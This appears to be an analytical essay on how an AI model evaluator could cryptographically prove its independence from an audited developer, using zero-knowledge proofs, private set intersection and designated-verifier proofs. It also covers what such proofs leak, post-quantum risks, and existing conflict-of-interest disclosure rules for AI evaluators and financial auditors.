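1. For each customer, the exchange publishes an identifier, which is a hash of the username and a random number, and Pedersen commitments to the binary digits of the balance.
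2. The exchange proves that no balance is negative. Otherwise it could add an invented customer with a negative balance to cancel out part of what it owes.
3. Anyone can add up the commitments to get a commitment to the total.
4. Each customer logs in, receives the random numbers for their own entry and checks that the identifier and balance are correct. This takes less than 10 milliseconds.
5. The exchange proves in zero knowledge that its assets cover the total.

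The identifiers also stop the exchange from pointing two customers with equal balances to the same entry.

Large exchanges now use this kind of proof. *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* (Mohamed and Karame, 2026) describes Binance's version, a hash tree of balances with a zero-knowledge proof that the balances add up to the committed total. Kraken, OKX and Gate.io have similar systems. *LPOR* (2026) proposes a simpler design in which the exchange publishes every balance under a pseudonym, so that anyone can add them up. If Tern did this, its competitors could see what each client pays, though not the clients' names.

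Tern could let its clients check their entries as exchange customers do. Each client would receive the recorded amount, random numbers and tree path for its own entry, and compare the amount with its contract. This would stop Tern from hiding D's $0.4 million in another client's entry, because that client would see the wrong amount.

Tern's clients could also prove a complaint more easily than an exchange's customers can. Dagher and colleagues acknowledge that a customer who finds an error has no cryptographic evidence of it, and that someone who dislikes an exchange could make up an error. In *Distributed Auditing Proofs of Liabilities* (DAPOL), Chalkias, Lewi and colleagues (2020) suggest that both sides sign a contract for every transaction and use the signatures as evidence. Tern's clients already have signed contracts, although a client that complained publicly would reveal that it is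 a client.

None of this helps if the missing client is D. An exchange customer wants to appear on the list because the entry represents money that the exchange owes them. D gains nothing from appearing on Tern's list, and appearing there would disqualify the evaluator that D has chosen.

The chance of detection depends on this difference. If an exchange has U customers and cheats F of them, and A customers chosen at random check their entries, the exchange's chance of escaping detection is at most (1 − A/U)<sup>F</sup>. An exchange with 2 million customers that omitted 10,000 of them would have less than a 1% chance of escaping even if only 1,000 customers checked. Tern omits only one client, which isn't going to complain, and the other eleven could all check their entries and find nothing wrong.

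Chalkias and colleagues warn that an exchange can learn from earlier audits which customers rarely check, and then omit those customers. Tern knows, without studying anyone's habits, that D will stay silent.

Mohamed and Karame examine a version of this problem that they call an off-the-books attack. An exchange that is short of funds asks a customer, Alice, to let it record her balance as zero. Alice does not check her entry, and in return the exchange lets her withdraw her money before other customers. She risks little because she can still check her entry at any time and complain that the exchange cheated her. Designers of earlier schemes had assumed that only honest customers needed protection, so their definitions of security did not cover such deals.

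As a remedy, Mohamed and Karame have each customer sign every change to their entry. The exchange publishes one commitment to the customers' public keys and another to their balances, and proves that every changed balance has a valid signature. A customer's balance can become zero only if they sign a withdrawal, and they can't then claim that the exchange wrongly removed it.

The signatures protect only customers who have registered a key. If D never registers with Tern, it has no entry to sign. If D does register, its entry starts at zero and stays there until D signs a change, so the two could have a secret contract while the entry remains at zero. Signatures become useful here only if a regulator requires D to sign the zero entry.

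Fee limits create another difficulty because an evaluator near its limit has a reason to exaggerate its total. Chalkias and colleagues assume that the company making the proof has no such reason. This is reasonable for exchanges and for one of their proposed applications, in which buyers check that a company has included their purchases in the revenue it reports for tax. But if D openly paid $1.36 million of Tern's $8.0 million, Tern could reduce D's share from 17% to just under 15% by inventing a client that paid $1.1 million. No real client would see anything wrong, so only a comparison with bank receipts would expose the invented one.

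Xin, Haghighi and colleagues (2024) point out that an exchange that makes proofs only on certain dates can under-report what it owes in between and correct its books before the next check. A list of Tern's clients on a single day would have the same weakness. A ledger of all payments over the year avoids this, but D could still delay payment until the year is over, so the accountant should list contracts by the date of the work as well as the date of payment.

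Evaluators could borrow some of the exchanges' software. Docs.rs' *dapol 0.4.0* describes an open-source version of DAPOL+, a later form of DAPOL. As of May 2024, however, its developers advised against using it in production because nobody had audited the code.

### A statement signed by the developer

D knows what it has given Tern, so a regulator could require D to sign a statement about it. For example, D could declare that during period W, no company in its group gave Tern, Tern's affiliates or anyone on the audit team any money, credits, shares or other benefits, except under the audit contract.

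This covers most of the ties that the accounts miss. D has records of the computing credits it gives out, the consultants it pays and the companies in its group, but it needs the names of Tern's affiliates and audit team to search them. The statement will still omit any tie that the search misses. In a large company, one office may not know that another bought a $20,000 training course, so D's finance staff should search payments across the whole group before anyone signs.

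Once D has signed under penalty, a proof about Tern's client list adds little support for the claim that D bought nothing else, because D can answer that question more fully than Tern's accountant can. The proof does provide a second source, however. If D's finance department overlooks a contract, Tern's accountant may find it, and the contradiction would alert the regulator. Financial auditors also use second sources when they ask a company's customers and banks to confirm balances directly.

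A proof from Tern is more useful for questions that D can't answer, such as whether D's fee is at most 15% of Tern's income, or whether Tern earns a third of its income from one of D's rivals. The best design is probably for D to sign a statement of the direct ties and the fee, and for Tern to use zero-knowledge proofs for the fee limit and its ties to other developers.

All of this fails if D and Tern lie together. Both may want to hide a contract, since Tern earns money from it and D may get a friendlier report. If they both sign false statements, every signature and proof will still be valid. No cryptographic method can detect a contract if everyone who knows about it denies that it exists.

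Requiring D's signature still makes collusion riskier, because D would have to make its own false statement, signed by a named executive. Otherwise, D could later say that it never knew what Tern had claimed. The deal also has to stay secret from D's financial auditor, who may come across the payment while checking D's spending.

### Comparing two confidential lists

Some ties run through other companies. Suppose an investment fund owns 12% of D and is also Tern's largest client. D's statement could still be true if neither D nor any company in its group has paid Tern anything extra. D knows its investors and Tern knows its clients, but neither wants to show the other its list.

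*Private set intersection* lets two parties find which names appear on both lists without revealing the rest. Researchers have studied it since the 1980s. One of the oldest methods uses the same elliptic-curve arithmetic as Pedersen commitments.

1. Tern hashes each client's company code to a point on the curve, multiplies each point by a secret number, a, and sends the results to D.
2. D multiplies each result by its own secret number, b, and sends them back in the same order.
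3. D also hashes its investors' codes to points, multiplies each by b and sends these to Tern, which multiplies them by a.
4. Tern compares the two sets. A company on both lists produces the same point in each, because multiplying by a and then by b gives the same result as multiplying by b and then by a.

The points for all the other companies look random. D could add its suppliers or any undisclosed subsidiaries to its list. If a list is already public, as the official list of D's group would be, Tern doesn't need this method and can prove that each name is absent.

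In this version, Tern learns which of D's investors are its clients. D may object to that, and an outsider still has to trust what Tern reports. A regulator could receive the result instead. *Labeled Delegated PSI and its Applications in the Public Sector* (Verslype, Kerschbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes such a protocol, designed with a government body that links citizens' tax, health and employment records. Several organisations supply the data, and only a separate collector learns which records match. The collector sees pseudonyms instead of real identifiers. It also receives the details that the organisations attached to each matching record, while the details of all other records stay encrypted.

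With this protocol, a regulator could learn that one company pays Tern $1.5 million a year and owns 12% of D, without learning the company's name or anything about Tern's other clients. That might be enough to decide whether the tie matters. If it isn't, the system could allow the company to be identified under strict legal conditions, a feature that Verslype and colleagues consider desirable in such systems.

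Their proof of security allows the organisations supplying the data to pool what they learn, but it assumes that they follow the protocol. That is reasonable for public agencies, but an evaluator with a conflict to hide has a motive to cheat. The simplest way is to enter a false list. If Tern left out the fund, the comparison would find no match.

D could also cheat to learn who Tern's clients are. *Faster Secure Comparisons with Offline Phase for Efficient Private Set Intersection* (2022) explains that even protocols designed to resist active cheating can't stop a dishonest party from replacing its list and learning part of the other party's. Only about forty companies are likely to hire an evaluator like Tern, so if D received the result and entered all forty as its "investors", it could learn almost all of Tern's clients.

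The usual protection is to have someone certify the lists beforehand. *Authenticated Private Set Intersection* (2025) distinguishes authorised intersection, in which a trusted authority signs each item on one party's list, from authenticated intersection, in which the protocol checks every party's list against one that the party announced earlier. Authenticated intersection suits Tern better because both sides have a motive to cheat. Tern would have to use the list its accountant signed, and D a shareholder register signed by whoever keeps it. Neither could then change its list for the comparison, but any client missing from Tern's list when the accountant signed it would still be missing.

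### Company codes and ownership records

An incorrect or inconsistent name can also hide a conflict, even if everyone is honest, because private set intersection usually finds only exact matches.

Using Legal Entity Identifiers (LEIs) instead of names avoids differences in spelling. More than two million organisations have an LEI, and its last two characters are check digits that catch most typing errors. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, which the Financial Stability Board set up in 2014, publishes the codes with each holder's name and address. It also oversees a newer, digitally signed form, the verifiable LEI (vLEI). With a vLEI, a company can prove that a code belongs to it, and an employee can prove their role there. D could attach one to its signed statement to show that the signer had the authority to sign.

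Comparing correct codes can still miss a tie, because each company in a group has its own code. Suppose Tern's client is Northgate Capital Management, which manages Northgate Growth Fund II, an investor in D. Both codes are valid but they don't match, so Tern and D would also need to enter the codes of parent companies and fund managers.

That requires ownership data, which is patchy. LEI records include a company's direct and ultimate parents, but a parent must include the company in its consolidated accounts. The records therefore identify most majority-owned subsidiaries but not an investor with a 12% stake. Many countries also keep registers of the people who ultimately own or control companies, often with a 25% threshold. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the rule that opened such registers to the general public, and in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies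 from reporting to its register.

Approximate matching would catch some of the spelling problems. Verslype and colleagues note that it needs far more computation and communication than exact matching because the software has to compare many more pairs, but they had databases of a million records in mind. Tern has twelve confidential clients, so even if D listed 300 investors and suppliers, the software would have only 3,600 pairs to compare, which would be manageable. A greater drawback is that approximate matching produces false matches, and each one could expose a client that has nothing to do with D.

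A regulator who receives a false match can ask about it and find that the two companies are unrelated. A missed match is harder to catch because it looks the same as no conflict, and with the names hidden, nobody can spot two similar ones by reading the lists. The whole check should therefore fail if any entry lacks a valid Legal Entity Identifier (LEI). Individuals and some small companies have no LEI, so the accountant would have to review them by hand.

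### Inspection and penalties

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) found that a cryptographic certificate about an AI model can be valid and still miss the property people care about. Tern's certificate has a similar limit, because it covers only a list of clients and people care whether Tern has a conflict of interest. Somebody therefore has to check from time to time whether the list matches Tern's actual business.

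An inspector can ask Tern to open its commitments and then compare the list with contracts, bank statements, emails and records of computing credits. Tern can't alter the list for the inspection, because an altered list wouldn't match the root that Tern published months earlier. Tern has to keep its random numbers so that it can open the commitments. The rules should treat missing numbers as a failed inspection, because a dishonest evaluator could otherwise avoid inspection by claiming to have lost them.

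Inspections deter cheating only if they are frequent enough or the penalties are large enough. Suppose Tern gains $0.4 million from its hidden contract. If a regulator inspects one evaluator in ten each year and finds a hidden contract half the time, Tern has a 5% chance of being caught. The expected penalty exceeds the gain only if the fine is more than $8 million, which is Tern's entire annual income. A small nonprofit couldn't pay that, so the fine is unlikely to deter it.

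The field is small enough that the regulator could practically inspect every evaluator every year, and a fine of just over $0.8 million would then be enough. The regulator could also fine D, which can afford a much larger penalty, or reject the audit so that D has to pay for another one. For Tern's managers, a ban on future audits might be worse than any fine.

The penalty for a false statement depends on who receives it. In the United States, someone who knowingly makes a materially false statement to a federal agency can go to prison for up to five years, while a false statement on an evaluator's own website may lead only to embarrassment. Tern and D should therefore both address their signed statements to a regulator, and the signers should be senior enough to have known about a hidden contract.

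Employees may be more likely than inspectors to discover a secret deal. Someone at D who worked with Tern on a consulting project probably won't examine a hash tree, but they can recognise that "D bought nothing from Tern except the audit" is false. Tern should publish that sentence next to the proof, with the address of the regulator's whistleblowing office.

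## What the proof itself gives away

The sentence "D bought nothing from Tern except the audit" helps whistleblowers, but it also helps anyone trying to identify Tern's confidential clients. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't prevent this. *State of the Art Report* (2023) sets out the formal definition, which limits what the exchange reveals beyond the claim but not what people can infer from the claim itself.

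### Ten developers and three clients

Suppose there are ten frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. The public knows that three of them are among Tern's twelve confidential clients, but not which three, so there are 120 possible combinations. If Tern publicly proves that it has no other business with D, then D isn't one of the three, and 84 combinations remain. Each time Tern audits another developer and publishes the same statement about it, outsiders can rule out another name.

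| Public statements | Possible sets of three clients | Chance that a given remaining developer is a client |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 30% |
| 1 | 84 | 33% |
| 3 | 35 | 43% |
| 5 | 10 | 60% |
| 6 | 4 | 75% |
| 7 | 1 | 100% |

The first few statements reveal little, but the seventh identifies all three clients, even though Tern has said nothing about them. The percentages apply to outsiders who start with no idea which developers are more likely to be clients. A competitor might already know that one developer has its own testing team and another has just advertised for outside help, and would then need fewer statements to identify the clients.

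Tern can make this harder by not revealing how many developers it works for. Outsiders then start with 1,024 possible sets of clients, from none of the ten developers to all of them, and each statement halves the number. After seven statements, eight sets remain, including the one in which Tern works for none of the developers.

This leak comes from the statement being proved, not from the cryptography. A letter from Tern's accountant with the same sentence in it would reveal just as much, and a proof only makes outsiders more certain that the sentence is true. Even the audit itself would reveal as much if the law banned other business with D and everyone trusted Tern to obey.

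Statements about fees also leak information if the verifier can choose the limit. Tern can prove that D supplies at most 15% of its income, but not that D supplies at most 10%. Anyone who knows that Tern earned $8.0 million can work out that D paid between $0.8 million and $1.2 million. Two more questions, at 12.5% and 11.25%, would narrow this to between $0.9 million and $1.0 million. The rule should therefore set one limit, and Tern should answer no questions about any other.

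### Refusals and silence

Suppose the rules are voluntary, and Tern audits a developer called E without publishing a proof. A journalist had thought there was a 30% chance that E was also a consulting client. Tern publishes a proof in nine out of ten cases where it truthfully can.

Out of 100 developers in E's position, 30 would be clients, and Tern couldn't publish a proof for any of them. It also wouldn't publish one for seven of the other 70. Of the 37 developers without a proof, 30 would be clients, so the journalist should now put the chance that E is a client at 81%. If Tern published proofs in only half the cases where it could, the figure would be 46%. If it never published any, the journalist would learn nothing from its silence.

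An evaluator that proves its independence for some audits and stays silent on others in effect discloses its conflicts. US intelligence agencies avoid a similar problem by refusing to confirm or deny that certain records exist. This protects real secrets only because the agencies give the same answer when they have no records.

Tern should likewise publish proofs for all its audits or for none. If it chooses all, it has to turn down any audit for which it couldn't make the proof. Turning down D because D is already a consulting client tells D nothing new. But if the rule also limits income from D's rivals, a refusal suggests to D that one of its nine rivals is a large client. Tern could say it has no staff available, which is often true of small firms, and D couldn't be sure why it was refused.

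### Clients outside the frontier group

Tern's other nine confidential clients are banks, ministries and small firms. Nobody asks Tern to prove that a particular bank isn't a client, because Tern doesn't audit banks. The seven statements that expose the three developers therefore rule out none of the other possible clients. If forty organisations are likely to hire Tern and ten are frontier developers, there are about 14 million ways to choose the other nine clients from the remaining thirty. A large consulting firm might have thousands of plausible clients, which would hide each actual client better.

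A bank loses some of this protection if it owns a large stake in D and the rules also cover D's investors. Apart from that case, the proof protects ordinary customers well but frontier developers badly, which is a problem because developers are the clients most likely to have an unreleased model to hide.

### What updates reveal

Suppose a developer announces that an unnamed firm has tested its new model, and two days later Tern publishes a new commitment to its client list. The commitment looks random, but its timing suggests that the developer may be a client of Tern's.

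The proof can also reveal a change in the length of the client list. Tern's hash tree has sixteen leaves, and the first and last must be dummies, so it has room for fourteen clients. A fifteenth would force Tern to use a tree with thirty-two leaves, and verifiers would need new settings to check the proofs.

If Tern makes a separate commitment to each client's payments and updates only the ones that have changed, observers might see that the same unnamed client paid in March, June and September. To prevent this, Tern can add a new random multiple of Q to every commitment, which changes the commitment but not the amount it hides, and then shuffle them. The accountant would have to sign the new set.

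If Tern fails to renew a proof, observers can read the lapse as a refusal and see when it began. Some internet companies use such a lapse as a deliberate signal. They publish a "warrant canary", a regular statement that they have received no secret government order, and stop publishing it if one arrives. If Tern proved every month that it had done no other business with D in the past year, and the proofs stopped after March, observers could guess that a consulting contract began in April. With yearly proofs, they could only guess the year.

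### Proofs that only one verifier can rely on

Tern can avoid most of these leaks by convincing the regulator and nobody else. An interactive proof comes close. In the example with the coloured balls, Ben's record would convince nobody else, because he could have invented it. But if Ben let a journalist on the telephone decide when to swap the balls, the journalist would be convinced too. *The Joint Signature and Encryption Revisited* (2016) describes this attack and a defence against it, the designated-verifier proof.

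The defence comes from *Designated Verifier Proofs and Their Applications* (Jakobsson, Sako and Impagliazzo, 1996), which describes proofs designed to convince only a chosen verifier. Tern would prove that either D bought nothing from Tern except the audit, or the maker of the proof knows the regulator's private key.

1. Many zero-knowledge proofs have three parts: an opening value, a random challenge and a response. Anyone who knows the challenge in advance can fake the other two parts.
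2. An either-or proof has two halves, each with its own challenge. The two challenges must add up to c, a number that comes from hashing both opening values.
3. Tern picks the challenge for the half about the regulator's key in advance and fakes that half.
4. This leaves only one possible challenge for the half about D. Tern couldn't have known it when it chose the opening values, so it has to answer from its real records.
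5. The regulator could do the reverse. It could fake the half about D and answer the other half with its own key, and the file would look the same.

The regulator knows that it didn't make the file and that nobody else has its key, so it can believe the statement about D. A journalist with a leaked copy can't tell whether Tern or the regulator made it. *LaSDVS* (2025) describes a signature scheme of this kind, designed to resist quantum computers, and defines a formal test for this property. A coin toss decides whether an attacker receives a real signature or one that the verifier made. The scheme passes if no practical attacker can guess correctly noticeably more than half the time.

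An eavesdropper who copies the file on its way to the regulator might work out that Tern made it, because the regulator hasn't yet had a chance to make it. *Strong* designated-verifier proofs prevent this. *On SDVS Sender Privacy In The Multi-Party Setting* (2021) gives one definition, under which anyone can make files that look genuine to everyone except the named verifier.

Such proofs may take less computation than public ones, according to *Privacy-preserving server-supported decryption* (2024), so computation isn't an obstacle. But Tern may have to satisfy several regulators. If it added all their keys to the either-or statement, any one of them could forge a proof and fool the others. Damgård, Haagh and colleagues address this problem in *Stronger Security and Constructions of Multi-Designated Verifier Signatures* with signatures that several named verifiers can check but not forge.

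The verifier must also know its own private key. If D were the verifier, it could register a public key and show that nobody knew the matching private key. The second half of the statement could not then be true, and the proof would convince everyone. Tern should ask any verifier to prove that it knows its private key.

Hardware can also defeat the scheme. Many devices contain a chip that can certify which software is running. Gunn, Vieitez Parra and Asokan (2019), in *Circumventing Cryptographic Deniability with Remote Attestation*, found that the recipient of a deniable message can use such a chip to convince outsiders that the message is real. A dishonest official might do the same with Tern's proof.

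Most people wouldn't need such evidence anyway. Leiken and Park argue that courts have always dealt with evidence that could have been forged, and that they rely on the circumstances around it. If a file leaked from the regulator's server along with emails discussing it, a newspaper would probably believe the file was genuine.

The biggest drawback is that the public can't check the proof and has to trust the regulator. The regulator also can't announce individual results, because "Tern passed for D" would let outsiders cross D off the list as before.

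### Publishing less, and on a schedule

If the public needs something to check, Tern could publish one statement each January: "Last year, Tern had no other business with any developer it audited." This hides what happened within the year. If Tern can't make the statement, outsiders learn that at least one audited developer had other business with it, but not which one. But a single $20,000 training course would cast doubt on every audit that year, and the statement might come months after an audit had influenced a decision. An annual statement also doesn't fix the problem of the ten developers, because developers usually announce who audited them.

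Publishing on fixed dates prevents the timing of a new commitment from revealing the event behind it. Tern could publish a commitment on the first day of every quarter, using new random numbers so that it looked different even if the list hadn't changed. The public record would then be up to three months out of date, but the regulator could require Tern to report new ties privately within a few days.

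The easiest remedy is to pad the list with dummy entries. A list of 1,024 commitments takes up only 32 kilobytes, but the accountant has to check that the padding is all dummy entries. Padding can't help if Tern advertises that it works with "three other leading labs".

### Secrets that have to last

Competitors can copy a public proof and keep it for decades. Whether they can ever extract anything from it depends on the kind of proof. *On the Design of Cryptographic Primitives* (2010) distinguishes proofs that reveal nothing even to someone with unlimited computing power from those that are safe only because extracting the secret would take too long.

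Commitments differ in the same way. Tern's Pedersen commitments hide its fees for ever, but they bind Tern to those fees only as long as it can't find x, the number for which Q = xP. If Tern knew x, it could open a commitment to v as any other amount v′ by replacing r with r + (v − v′)/x. Nobody can ever falsely open a commitment that fits only one amount, but someone with enough computing power could find that amount by trying every possible one.

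A break would therefore let attackers forge proofs in some parts of the scheme and expose clients in others. The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) warns that a large quantum computer could do similar damage by decrypting data and defeating the checks that systems use to identify each other.

| Part | How long it hides the data | What a break of elliptic curves would allow |
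|---|---|---|
| Pedersen commitments to fees and income | For ever | Tern could open them to false amounts |
| BBS credential proof | For ever | Anyone could forge the accountant's signature |
| Hash tree of clients | As long as the hash function holds | Nothing |
| Tokens in zkLedger | As long as the curve holds | Anyone could work out the amounts |
| Private set intersection | As long as the curve holds | Each side could work out the other's list |
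| Most ordinary encrypted connections | As long as the curve holds | Anyone who had recorded the messages could read them |

Tern can make the hash tree safer by using 64-byte random numbers with a 32-byte hash. Every possible company code would then almost certainly fit every leaf, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't reveal the clients.

The proofs themselves also need to hide the data permanently, and mistakes here are easy to miss. In 2024, Marek Sefranek showed that an early specification of PLONK, the system suggested for Tern's client list, did not meet this standard, and proved that the corrected version does.

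Private set intersection is the most exposed part. In the method that Tern and D might use to compare clients with investors, D receives each client's code as a point on the curve, multiplied by Tern's secret number a. If D kept these points and could later break the curve, it could take each of the forty likely clients in turn, assume that the first point belonged to that client, and calculate a. It could then check whether that value also matched the other eleven points to likely clients, and the correct value would identify all twelve.

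### The discoveries of December 2026

A break of this kind may be closer than most people expected. On 2 December 2026, three US government agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" (Anthropic, 2026). They said these weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

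Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named an algorithm. On 6 December, Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that the government hadn't named one either, and that nobody had said whether the discoveries weaken the affected systems or break them.

Outside experts have tried to draw inferences from guidance the US National Security Agency (NSA) published on 2 December. The guidance tells operators of sensitive government systems to look for several algorithms, including pairing-based cryptography and all elliptic curves except two large ones. This matters for Tern because BBS and PLONK use pairings, and Bulletproofs usually runs on a smaller curve.

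Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that the common 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Steven Bellovin, in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), also inferred that some curves are no longer strong enough, and noted that RSA was still acceptable. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance already preferred the same large curve and RSA keys, so the new list might have looked the same without any discovery.

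Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. But *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

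If Valsorda is right, a dishonest evaluator may eventually be able to forge a proof like Tern's. A proof the regulator received before anyone could forge one would still be good evidence. But Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their exact discovery dates, and someone else may have found the same weaknesses earlier, so the regulator can't tell when forgery became possible.

The accountant can limit the damage by also signing a hash of the whole ledger combined with a long random number. An inspector could then hold Tern to that hash even if Tern had learned to open its Pedersen commitments falsely. The accountant should use ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, or a 3,072-bit RSA key as a stopgap. For new proofs, Tern could switch to a system that relies only on hash functions. The proof file might grow from 2 kilobytes to 100 or more, which hardly matters for one proof per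 audit.

A newer scheme isn't necessarily safer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that its researchers had used an AI model to significantly weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic has since published theoretical attacks on lattices, the mathematics behind ML-DSA. The two companies said these attacks are unrelated to the undisclosed weaknesses, and after assessing them, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards.

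Tern's most urgent job is to move its connections to post-quantum encryption before it sends anyone its client list, though this has little to do with the proof. It has to send its ledger to the accountant, and perhaps to a regulator. Many encrypted connections still rely on 256-bit curves, and the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later.

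## Conflicts that must still be disclosed by name

Tern's proofs show that a tie is absent or small, in this case that D bought nothing except the audit and that its fee stayed under a limit. If Tern has a real conflict, it can't make such a proof, and readers can infer from the missing proof only that something may be wrong. To decide how far to trust Tern's findings, they need to know who the other party is, how much money or influence is involved, and what Tern did about the conflict. A $20,000 training course for one of D's subsidiaries is a small worry, while a $2 million contract with D's closest rival is a larger one, though less so if the people who worked on that contract stayed away from the audit.

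A proof can therefore replace disclosure only when no tie exists. Existing rules and past disputes mostly support this distinction, though some rules require less than a name and American bankruptcy law requires much more.

### What Illinois requires

Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of AI models when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Section 10(d) requires the auditor's report to list the people who worked on the audit and to describe both the firm's procedures for managing conflicts and "any conflicts of interest of any personnel involved in the audit".

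The Illinois General Assembly required the firm to list its staff's conflicts, but not its clients or the firm's own conflicts. If Tern earned a third of its income from one of D's rivals, it would have to explain how it manages such situations. It would have to report the contract itself only if it gave someone on the audit team a conflict, for example because that person had worked on it.

The Act doesn't define "conflict of interest" or specify how much detail the auditor has to give. "One team member tested a model for another developer in March" might satisfy the Act without naming the developer. A confidentiality clause like OpenAI's lets an evaluator disclose what the law requires, but if Tern named a client, the client could argue that the law only required Tern to report the conflict.

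Tern gives the report to D, which then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. D may redact whatever is necessary to protect its own trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law, but it may not redact to protect Tern's trade secrets. A clause in Tern's contract with a bank isn't a law, so D would probably have no ground for removing the bank's name. Tern should assume that D will see the name of any client in the report and that the name will then become public.

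D's right to redact could also hide a conflict that readers ought to see. If a member of the audit team had helped D with an unannounced product, D could call the product a trade secret and black out the entry. D would have to describe and justify the redaction, as far as secrecy allowed, but the state might be unable to check. DLA Piper found no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to see the unredacted report. D only has to keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

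An auditor can reduce this risk by negotiating the right to tell readers about redactions, as METR did for its October assessment of Anthropic. METR also listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Tern could ask permission to state how many conflicts its report contains, so that readers would notice if D published only three of four. Tern could also publish a hash of each entry, blinded with a random number, on the day it delivered the report. An inspector who later obtained the full text could then confirm that nobody had rewritten it.

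### What evaluators already disclose

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, goes further than Illinois because it covers the evaluator as well as its staff. Section 2.4 requires an evaluator to disclose potential conflicts, and the standard also requires it to publish a conflict of interest policy and follow it. A checklist turns the duty to disclose into specific questions.

A zero-knowledge proof of a checklist answer can omit conflicts that a written disclosure would reveal. A proof of METR's "No" on simultaneous employment at Anthropic would have been valid, but it would have left out one evaluator's job talks with the company. Readers know about those talks because METR described them in prose, in disclosures that Bak-Coleman cites.

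In another example from Bak-Coleman, a researcher consulted for OpenAI on how persuasive its models might be, and OpenAI listed that person as a contributor to its safety report on GPT-4o. The same researcher later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. The consulting had ended, so a proof that nobody on the team currently worked for OpenAI could have been true. With the researcher's name and the subject of the earlier work, a reader can see that the same person helped assess the model for both OpenAI and Transluce.

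SecureBio states its funding in every public report and discloses other potential conflicts relevant to the assessment. Developers see a draft and can flag confidential business information for removal, but they can't remove unfavourable results. If SecureBio redacts anything, it tells readers whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

SecureBio's funding also shows why readers need an amount and an explanation. In 2026, SecureBio announced a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI and has an almost identical board. The grant funds SecureBio's work on detecting outbreaks, while a separate division evaluates AI models, including OpenAI's. A proof about payments from OpenAI would not cover this grant unless the official list of OpenAI's group included the Foundation. The announcement let readers weigh the tie against SecureBio's precautions,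 such as separate leadership and budgets, and against the serious criticisms of GPT-5.5's safeguards that the AI division had published while the grant was undecided.

Other evaluators would have turned the money down. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out miscellaneous grants and investments from organisations that Apollo evaluates or expects to evaluate. Apollo does ask for a fair market price for its evaluations. It also recuses anyone with a financial interest in the organisation being evaluated from the evaluation.

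Recusal matters because disclosure alone may do little good. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had volunteers guess the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was high. When these advisers had to disclose their incentive, they recommended even higher figures, and the volunteers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. An evaluator that discloses a conflict but doesn't recuse itself could leave its readers worse off than if it had said nothing.

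*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that disclosure and recusal can deal with financial conflicts, but that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain. An evaluator that recused everyone with strong views on AI might have no staff left. It can at least disclose where its money and leaders come from, which Bak-Coleman had to piece together from members' websites.

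Government guidance also favours disclosure. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation department (ISED) advises evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer or deployer of the system they test. Readers can then decide whether they want another evaluator to check the results. The guidance, part of a series from an international network of government AI institutes, accepts that evaluators should withhold some information, but its examples (dangerous test material, methods of defeating safeguards, and questions that might end up in a model's training data) do not include clients' names.

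### What financial auditors disclose

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that evaluators could be required to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts, as financial auditors already are. Financial auditors disclose a lot, but different readers see different parts of it.

In the EU, Article 13 of Regulation 537/2014 requires any firm that audits public-interest entities, such as listed companies, banks and insurers, to publish an annual transparency report naming every such entity it audited during the year. The firm may leave out a name only in exceptional circumstances, to reduce an imminent and significant threat to someone's personal security, and it must be able to show its supervisor that the threat exists.

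This is a weaker precedent for naming Tern's clients than it appears. The list covers audit clients, whose auditors are already public because they sign the published accounts. It doesn't cover companies that only buy tax advice or consulting. The equivalent rule would make Tern name the developers it audits, who usually announce the audits anyway, but not its twelve confidential clients.

The EU report also splits the firm's turnover into four categories:

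- audits of public-interest entities and their groups;
- audits of other clients;
- permitted non-audit work for companies the firm audits;
- non-audit work for everyone else.

A reader can see how much the firm relies on selling other services to the companies it audits, without seeing what any one client paid. American listed companies disclose similar information as clients, publishing each year what they paid their auditor for the last two years, divided into audit, audit-related, tax and all other fees. D could easily publish the same breakdown of what it paid Tern, and this would reveal nothing about Tern's other clients.

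Rule 3526 of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of listed companies, covers ties that go beyond fees. Before accepting a new audit, a firm must describe in writing every relationship with the company, or with the people who oversee its financial reporting, that "may reasonably be thought to bear on independence". It must give this description to the audit committee, a group of the company's directors, and discuss the possible effects with them. At least once a year, it must repeat these steps and confirm in writing that it is independent.

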